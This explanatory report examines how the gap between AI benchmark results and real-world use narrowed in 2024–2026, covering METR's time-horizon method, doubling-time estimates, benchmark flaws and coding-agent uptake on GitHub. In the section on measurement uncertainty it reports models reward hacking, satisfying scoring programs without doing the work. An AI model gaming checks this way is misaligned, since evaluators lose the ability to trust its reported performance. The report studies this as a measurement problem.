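# How fast the gap between AI benchmarks and real-world deployment narrowed in 2024–2026, and what the trend implies

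## What is the gap between AI benchmarks and deployment, and how can it be measured?

The benchmark-to-deployment gap is the difference between what artificial intelligence (AI) systems achieve on tests and what they achieve in ordinary use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems with one another and over time. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes benchmarks as "standardized tests" for AI. Deployment is the use of a system by people and firms in their own work, on tasks that nobody has prepared for it in advance.

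Much of the evidence on the gap concerns agents. An agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) combined with a scaffold. The scaffold is software that gives the model tools and returns their results, which the model uses to choose its next step. A coding agent plans, writes, runs and corrects code over many steps, whereas earlier programming assistants only suggested the next lines.

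Researchers questioned what test scores mean before these agents existed. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that benchmarks stand in for vague abilities such as "language understanding", which no finite set of test items can represent. Lee (2026) makes a similar point about the workplace in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas tasks at work connect to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that may shift halfway through.

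Most widely used benchmarks test AI with no person involved, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but in many deployments people supervise and steer the system. Human involvement can narrow or widen the gap. A person may correct an agent that would have failed alone, but benchmark scores don't count the time spent checking its work. Some scores are also unreliable, since a review that the report cites found that 2% to 42% of questions were invalid across nine common tests.

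In 2024 and 2025, AI systems with excellent test scores automated little everyday work, and some people found this reassuring. They reasoned that the systems were being held back by unreliability, missing context, the effort of checking their work, or lack of permission. Cyberattacks and weapons projects are also long and messy, so the same friction should slow an AI system there too, whether a person was misusing it or it was acting on its own. The strength of this reassurance argument depends on whether the friction lasts. A similar argument about the economy was still current in November 2026, when Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* called the real-world impact of the past year's gains "surprisingly modest" and doubted that massive disruption would reach most professions in 2027 or 2028.

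### Four levels of deployment

"Deployed" can mean several things, and a high figure at one level is a poor predictor of the figure at the next. The lowest level is access, the share of people or firms that have a tool available through a subscription, a company licence or a feature that a vendor has added to software they already own. Access is easy to count from sales records, but those records don't show whether anyone opens the tool.

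Regular use, the share of people who use the tool daily or weekly, excludes idle licences. Like access, it measures uptake but not depth of use. A programmer who asks one question each morning counts the same as one who has the tool build whole features, and a firm with a trial in one department may give the same survey answer as a firm that has reorganised around agents.

The next level above regular use is delegated work that the tool finishes without correction. This level is the closest to what benchmarks measure, because each task either succeeds or fails, but the success rate depends on which tasks workers choose to delegate. The rate looks high if they delegate only what they expect an agent to manage, and it can stay flat for a year if they delegate much harder tasks as agents improve. A success rate therefore means little without the length or difficulty of the tasks. It can also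 miss corrections made weeks after someone accepted the work.

The highest level is change in final output, such as more software released or faster research by the same staff. Employers and economists care most about this level, but it is the hardest to interpret. Output can stay flat because something else, such as review or customer demand, limits it, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

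An experiment by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, illustrates how AI work can be acceptable but improve results only slightly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that METR had six AI models try to improve a public project in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas could in principle go into the project, but the two best models achieved speed-ups of only about 1% and 1.5%. METR estimated that human work costs roughly $2,500 per one-percent speed-up, a figure it considers very uncertain. It also defined an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

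Workers' own impressions are a poor substitute for output figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In informal polls, staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff had answered with little effort and because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

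### The time horizon

Comparing a benchmark with deployment requires a unit that both share. Access and regular use are measured as percentages of people, and output is measured in products or money. Delegated work can be measured by task length, which a benchmark can also use. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, bases its measure on this unit. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate.

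The method starts with a set of tasks, originally 170, that vary widely in length. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing graphics-processor code to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies takes eight hours. Software scores every task. METR (2026) later enlarged the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or longer.

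People then make timed attempts at the tasks. Kwa and colleagues hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

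Next, each AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at human performance. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the researchers describe the decline for each agent with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of human time. The logarithm makes the step from one minute to two count as much as the step from one hour to two. Without logarithms, the same curve reads

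$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The researchers choose *h* and *β* to fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction becomes 1/2, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls away as tasks lengthen.

It remains to read off the length at the chosen success rate. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the general solution:

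$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 80% success the term in brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if the slope is 1 and a sixteenth if the slope is 0.5.

Fitting a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the agent can do and some that it cannot. Lee notes that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, METR's confidence interval for the model's 50% horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

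### Why the 80% figure is so much shorter

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The difference can be larger. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Success declines gradually with task length, so raising the success rate from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues conclude that models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks still cannot do moderately long ones reliably.

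Part of the difference, however, comes from the choice of curve. A logistic curve implies almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

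Much real work demands more than 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of a given length, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such an agent is more useful than its average success rate suggests if the user can tell these groups apart.

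A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the task, like a newly hired employee. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on their own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than the code's maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. An "eight-hour task" on this scale may therefore take an experienced employee an hour.

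The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, because most involve other people and have measures of success that no program can score. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported METR's next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new round included tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

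### Difference, ratio and lag

Suppose an AI system has a time horizon of eight hours on a benchmark but only one hour in records of delegated work, at the same success rate. The gap can be measured as a difference (seven hours), a ratio (8 to 1), or a lag, which is the time between AI reaching a given level on the benchmark and reaching it in ordinary work.

These three measures can diverge even when progress is steady. For example, deployed performance could trail the benchmark by a fixed 12 months while both double every four months, the pace Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart.

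| | Benchmark horizon | Deployed horizon | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 1 hour | 7 hours | 8 | 12 months |
| After one year | 64 hours | 8 hours | 56 hours | 8 | 12 months |
| After two years | 512 hours | 64 hours | 448 hours | 8 | 12 months |

If deployment trails the benchmark by twelve months and both double every four months, the benchmark is always 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times higher. The difference between them grows eightfold a year, even though the lag stays the same. For a lag *L* and a shared doubling time *T*, the ratio of benchmark to deployment is 2 to the power *L/T*.

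The ratio and the lag can change differently when the pace of progress changes. If the doubling time falls from eight months to four and the lag stays at 12 months, the ratio rises from about 2.8 to 8, even though deployment is no further behind in time. If the ratio stays at 8 instead, the lag shrinks from 24 months to 12. The difference in scores can also mislead on tests with a maximum score, because once systems approach 100% it can only shrink, whatever happens at work.

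Also, nobody can observe a lag until deployment has caught up. Suppose benchmark performance doubles every four months, deployed performance doubles every eight, and benchmark performance is now eight times deployed performance. The benchmark passed today's deployed level 12 months ago, but deployment will take another 24 months to reach today's benchmark level.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, prefers to express the gap as a ratio. He calculates that, at 80% success, task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in company records at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. If task length doubles every four months, a ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months, which sounds much less dramatic. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings, but he argues that real-world performance is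 growing more slowly than benchmark performance, which would make the wait longer.

The comparison also depends on which people are timed. Naam mentions an estimate that experts in a field may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times set METR's task lengths. If the full factor of ten applied to his comparison, the ratio of 33 would drop to about 3, and the 20 months to about seven.

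This kind of error affects trends less, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. At four months per doubling, even a tenfold error moves a forecast date by only about 13 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to include the uncertainty in human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, a possible bias that remained untested for lack of data.

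## How fast did benchmark performance grow from 2024 to 2026?

METR's time horizon is the longest consistent record of benchmark progress in these years. At the start of 2024, the best AI models had 50% horizons of a few minutes. In May 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though it warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

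### METR's horizons by model

METR's values come from different sets of tasks and different calculations. METR used its original suite of 170 tasks until the end of 2025 and moved to the enlarged suite of 228 in January 2026. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps a fitted curve from following random noise. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

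The table gives 50% horizons. The two "before correction" columns come from METR's comparison of its suites. The last column comes from a rounded list that Lee published in April 2026, except for the Mythos Preview value, which METR added in May.

| Model | Date | 170 tasks, before correction | 228 tasks, before correction | 228 tasks, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 min | 4 min | 4 min |
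| o1 | December 2024 | – | – | 40 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 1 h | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min | – |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1 h 49 min | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 3 h |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2 h 2 min | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 h 53 min | – | – |
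| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | – | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | – | – | at least 16 h |

Changing the test tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% when METR moved to the new suite. On the new suite, the corrected values show fourfold growth in the six months between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing GPT-5's old estimate with Opus 4.6's 12 hours would give fivefold growth instead.

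The 80% horizon grew much more slowly in 2025. On the old suite, it was 20 minutes for both o3 and Claude Opus 4 and 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR figures posted on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes in November. Between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon rose by about a third while the 50% horizon tripled. One reply to tdo took GPT-5's 25 minutes as strong evidence against the fastest curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025.

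That curve was far too steep for 2025, but the slow growth may not reflect a lasting problem with reliability. METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar over the longer series. The 80% figure is also the one that a few failures on very short tasks can lower, as METR's experiment with Claude Opus 4.6's results showed. That model's 80% horizon on the new suite was about an hour.

### From seven months to 3.6

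In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 the usual estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Horizons grow a little over threefold a year at the first rate and about tenfold at the second.

Much of the change comes from the choice of starting year and tasks. METR calculated doubling times for several periods on both suites in January 2026, before the correction:

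| Models released since | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter on both suites when the period starts later. The new suite shortens it further for recent periods because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those for newer models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It re-tested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and none from before 2023, so the 196-day figure in the right-hand column is based partly on old estimates.

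A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the new suite's figures for 2023 onwards and 2024 onwards. The drop from seven months to 3.6 therefore doesn't show that progress kept accelerating through 2026. Most of the drop was already visible in January if you excluded models from before 2023.

Even so, the pace since 2023 looks faster than the long-run average. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days for the period since 2023 on the new suite, and 162 to 223 days for the whole period on the old suite. The intervals nearly overlap, and the difference in tasks explains some of the gap between them.

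Forecasts based on the older trend soon proved too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted what the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours. She allowed for some acceleration and gave a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

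### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

She had good reason to be cautious. METR has timed people on just five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the other 26. The additional long tasks did reduce the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Claude Opus 4.6's interval still runs from 5 to 66 hours, and its lower end is about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's central estimate.

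These intervals overstate the uncertainty about which model is better. They show how much a model's horizon might change if METR drew a new set of tasks, but the models being compared mostly attempt the same tasks. The ranking of the models is therefore more certain than their estimated horizons in hours.

Failed human attempts add to the uncertainty. METR averages only the successful attempts, so someone who works on a task for ten hours and gives up has no effect on the task's estimated length. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the confidence intervals by 14%.

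Cheating by the models is a larger problem. Because software scores the tasks, a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for suspicious runs automatically and by hand, and several reviewers then decide how to score them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

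Critics also object to what the chart leaves out. In response to the excitement about Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that the model had exhausted METR's tasks only at 50% success. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he notes that the same suite leaves plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He is right that the ceiling depends on the success rate, although the 80% horizon has the curve-fitting problems already described.

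In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the measure more completely. He considers the sample of human workers too small and too closely connected to METR. He also cites differences that METR lists between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize mistakes. These differences cast more doubt on the horizons themselves than on their growth rate, because models released in 2024 and 2026 face the same simplified conditions.

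### Does human time measure difficulty?

The horizon also relies on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Their simpler model predicts the chance *p* that AI model *j* completes a task of human length *t*:

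$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the AI model's ability, and *β* sets how strongly difficulty reduces success. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. In METR's approach, *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it curve but never slope downwards, and used the same *f* for every AI model. Their second version also gives each task its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the curve, and lets related tasks deviate from the curve together.

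A more flexible curve always fits existing data better, so they tested its predictions on tasks not used to fit it. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. Both of their versions beat the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, although most of the improvement came from a few mid-range AI models.

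The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. In the flat part, a task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI model than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

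This changes the estimates most for six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, including GPT-4o. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new methods give nearly the same estimates for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth.

They also found that METR's horizons follow their ability scores almost perfectly once both are on the same scale, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. If the chart showed true horizons, the line would climb steeply as the leading models crossed the flat region and more slowly afterwards.

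The result makes extrapolation riskier. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If the curve has another flat region, for example between two days and two weeks, a small gain in ability would lengthen horizons sharply. If it steepens instead, horizons would grow slowly even as models kept improving. The relationship between human time and difficulty is also weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which human time predicted AI success poorly on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

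### What the November 2026 update added

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended METR's measurements to more open-ended work and to tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. They chose tasks that bear on whether AI can speed up AI research and development. The human times for the very long tasks are again estimates, so the new suite covers longer tasks but those times remain uncertain.

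Performance continued to grow exponentially on tasks that software can check. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces what the successful attempts had in common. This works best when software can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. Choosing a promising research direction allows no such check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right.

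Two of the new tests required judgement of this kind. The first was designing AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but the designs improved. METR rated those from models a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth running.

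In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments. They did worse than people, on a task where no program can supply the correct answer.

These results show improvement but are not enough to estimate a doubling time. Two ratings a year apart cannot be converted into hours of human work, and researchers must read and score every design themselves, which limits how many they can collect. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them. OpenAI reported a similar weakness that week. Its models were less successful on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite.

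### Checks from other benchmarks

Scores on OSWorld, another well-known agent benchmark, also rose quickly, but they are percentages of tasks completed, so they cannot keep doubling. OSWorld, released in April 2024, gives an agent 369 tasks on a working computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. A script checks whether the computer ended up in the right state. The best model at launch completed about 12% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. In September 2025 Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a revised version. The rapid gains therefore extended beyond writing code, although OSWorld, too, consists of tasks that software can check.

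As scores approach the maximum, flaws in a benchmark can make it a poor measure of ability, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Models taking it try to fix real problems from public software projects, and a fix counts if it passes the project's tests. According to another reply to tdo in August 2025, the best score was 75%, up from about 64% when *AI 2027* appeared that April. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped treating the benchmark as a useful measure of coding ability and published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

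Familiar problems raise a model's score without any gain in skill, while faulty tests lower it by rejecting some correct solutions. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, so the faulty ones are at least 16% of it. A very capable model might therefore struggle to score much above 84% unless it happened to know the expected solutions. Near that level, small differences between leading models are weak evidence of which is the better programmer. Even when the tests are sound, passing them is limited evidence, since maintainers of real projects may still reject the code.

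The research institute Epoch AI built its Capabilities Index to avoid depending on any one benchmark. The index combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a statistical method behind many school examinations that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together. It can use harder benchmarks to keep measuring progress as models reach the maximum score on older ones, and its scale has no upper limit. But Nguyen and Fithian note that its points, unlike hours of work, have no everyday meaning.

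Epoch's scores for leading models rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. It later estimated a rise of 14 points a year for the two years to September 2026.

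The index and METR's chart use different units but show similar growth. On METR's tasks, ability rises linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon, so a constant yearly gain in index points should correspond to a constant doubling time. Epoch's 90% acceleration is close to what a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would imply, although the two estimates cover different periods. Both measures suggest that progress sped up around 2024. Epoch's figures show little sign of a second acceleration in 2026, and Marcus notes that even Mythos Preview was not far off the index's trend.

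Unreleased models may be improving at a different rate. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That is only about a sixth faster than Epoch's rate.

The acceleration looks much larger at Anthropic. METR estimates that progress there has been twice as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the difference comes from unreleased models. With public models alone, one can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Including recent internal models makes that argument harder to defend and brings the estimated acceleration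 on Epoch's index to about 1.9 times.

Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, even for the researchers who saw it.

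## How quickly did programmers take up coding agents?

Programmers' use of agents grew quickly too. At the start of 2025, coding agents were rare in public software projects. By April 2026, between a quarter and a third of established projects on GitHub, the most widely used website for hosting code, showed traces of coding agents. In a sample of projects less than eight months old, the share was about three-quarters. There is weaker evidence on how much of the work agents did in those projects.

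### Traces in public code

Earlier programming assistants left no trace in the code for researchers to find, because a suggested line looks like any other once a programmer accepts it. Coding agents often save their own changes, and researchers can see this in a project's public history. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually saves its work as a commit, which is a set of changes with a message and an author. By default, it adds a line to the message naming Claude as co-author.

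OpenAI's Codex works mainly through pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a project. Researchers can recognise many of them because the name of the branch that holds the changes begins with "codex/". Many projects also contain a configuration or guidance file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, with instructions that an agent reads before starting work.

A search for only one of these traces can miss most of the activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. A search for commits authored by Claude's own account found 28,154 Claude Code commits up to November 2025. That was 3.3% of the 850,157 found when the search also covered commit messages containing Claude's signature.

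Pull requests and commits also give opposite impressions of which agents people use. The table compares Khosravani and Mockus's commit counts with pull-request counts from AIDev, an independent dataset.

| Agent | Pull requests, December 2024 to July 2025 | Commits up to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot (agent version in the commit count) | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
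| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex barely appears in the commit record because projects often "squash" its pull requests, combining all the changes into one new commit without the agent's name. Claude Code mostly commits directly, so a count of pull requests over the period that AIDev covers would have missed 79% of the projects whose commits showed that Claude Code was used.

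Even a combined search misses hidden use. Programmers can turn off Claude Code's signature in its settings, and some check an agent's work and then commit it under their own name. Others list the agent's files in .gitignore, which keeps them out of the public project. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 40% of projects with some sign of an agent had no such sign in their commits.

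The method can also overcount. A guidance file may remain in a project after its owner has stopped using the agent. A commit that names Claude as co-author may contain code that a person largely rewrote. When someone squashes a partly AI-written pull request into one commit, researchers have to label the whole commit as AI-assisted.

False matches are a smaller problem. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues checked about 400 files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests by hand and found eight clear errors among the commits, one among the pull requests and none among the files. Their search therefore identifies traces reliably, but a trace may come from anything between one afternoon's trial and daily use. They think their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

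### Established projects and new ones

Robbes and colleagues have estimated uptake several times. In mid-October 2025, they put the share of GitHub projects with traces of coding agents at 15% to 19%. For the later estimate in *Agentic Much?*, they used 128,018 projects from a list downloaded in August 2025. Each had at least 100 commits, 5,000 lines of code and 10 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), and had been active in the previous three months. These conditions exclude the great majority of GitHub's repositories, many of which are copies, exercises or abandoned experiments.

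On 21 February 2026, 15,467 of these projects had agent files or mentioned them in .gitignore. Another 12,951 had AI-assisted commits or pull requests but no such files. The two groups make up 22.2% of the sample, which is the low estimate.

The high estimate allows for undetected use. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had detectable AI-assisted commits. If the same proportion of users can be detected from commits among projects without files, the 12,951 are 61% of a total of about 21,220, and overall uptake is 28.7%. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation. Some of the projects with files but no detectable AI-assisted commits may have stopped using the agent, which would make the correction too large.

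*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the team's analysis of the older projects in April 2026 and applied it to 12,794 projects created after August 2025.

| Projects | Date of analysis | Number of projects | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Mid-October 2025 | – | 15% | 19% |
| Established | 21 February 2026 | 128,018 | 22.2% | 28.7% |
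| Established | Early April 2026 | 127,670 | 26.5% | 32.9% |
| New | Early April 2026 | 12,794 | 71.8% | 76.2% |

The rise between February and April reflects change over time, since the projects and the method were almost the same. The low estimate grew by about four percentage points in those six weeks. It had grown by about seven points in the four months from October to February, though better detection may explain part of that. The October paper counted about three dozen agents on the market, whereas the February analysis had search rules for 63.

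Both figures date from April, so the difference between 26.5% and 71.8% reflects which projects were sampled. Part of it is a real difference between old and new projects. A new project can choose its tools freely, while an established team has habits and rules to change. In February, projects up to about a year old were three times as likely to have agent files as those more than a decade old.

The selection rules probably exaggerate the difference. A new project had at most seven months to reach 100 commits and 5,000 lines, which is easier with an agent. So the sample may leave out many new projects whose owners work more slowly without one, as Robbes and colleagues acknowledge. Among the new projects, 72% of the youngest had agent files, compared with 44% of those about six months old. Uptake may have risen that fast, but the youngest projects also had the least time to reach 100 commits,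 so an agent would have helped them most.

The new sample is also unusual because many of its projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and one individual created more repositories with agent traces than Microsoft did. The sample therefore doesn't show that programmers use agents in three-quarters of all new software. Adding the new projects to the established ones raises the low estimate for April from 26.5% to 30.6%.

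Uptake grew unevenly. In the established projects, it sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic first released Claude Code, and again in mid-May, around when several competing agents appeared. Growth slowed between September and December, and an early version of the study noted hints of this. It then picked up sharply at the start of 2026. Robbes and colleagues link this rise to the stronger models released in late 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.5. If they are right, wider uptake lagged better models by only weeks, although the timing alone cannot rule out other causes.

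### How much of the code agents write

A project counts as an adopter after a single AI-assisted commit, so the adoption rate is a poor measure of how heavily projects use AI. The share of commits that are AI-assisted is a better one. Among established projects with detectable AI-assisted commits, the median share since adoption was 6.7% as of February 2026, and a quarter of projects were above 18.6%.

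The share is a little higher when researchers count commits separately for each programming language. Counted this way, the median for established projects was 7.8% in February and about 10% in April, and the median for new projects was nearly 30%. In a quarter of the new projects, the share was about 75% or more. Depth of use therefore grew over the six weeks, but the difference between new and established projects was again much larger than that growth.

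These shares are probably too low, especially for new projects. The median commit that appears to be human-written added 10 lines in established projects and 29 in new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people suddenly began writing so much more at a time, and suspect that many of these commits contain unlabelled AI work. AI's share of commits also understates its share of code, because AI-assisted commits tend to be larger. In February, the median AI-assisted commit in established projects added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a human one.

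Large established projects were more likely than small ones to have agent files, but a smaller share of their commits were AI-assisted. It takes only one enthusiast among many contributors to add a file, and the rest may keep working as before.

Khosravani and Mockus studied projects with at least one AI-assisted commit between December 2025 and April 2026. The AI share of commits in these projects rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. Only part of this fourfold increase came from heavier use by projects that already used agents, because the group includes projects that first tried one in February or March.

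Companies report much higher shares, using their own definitions. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30%. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

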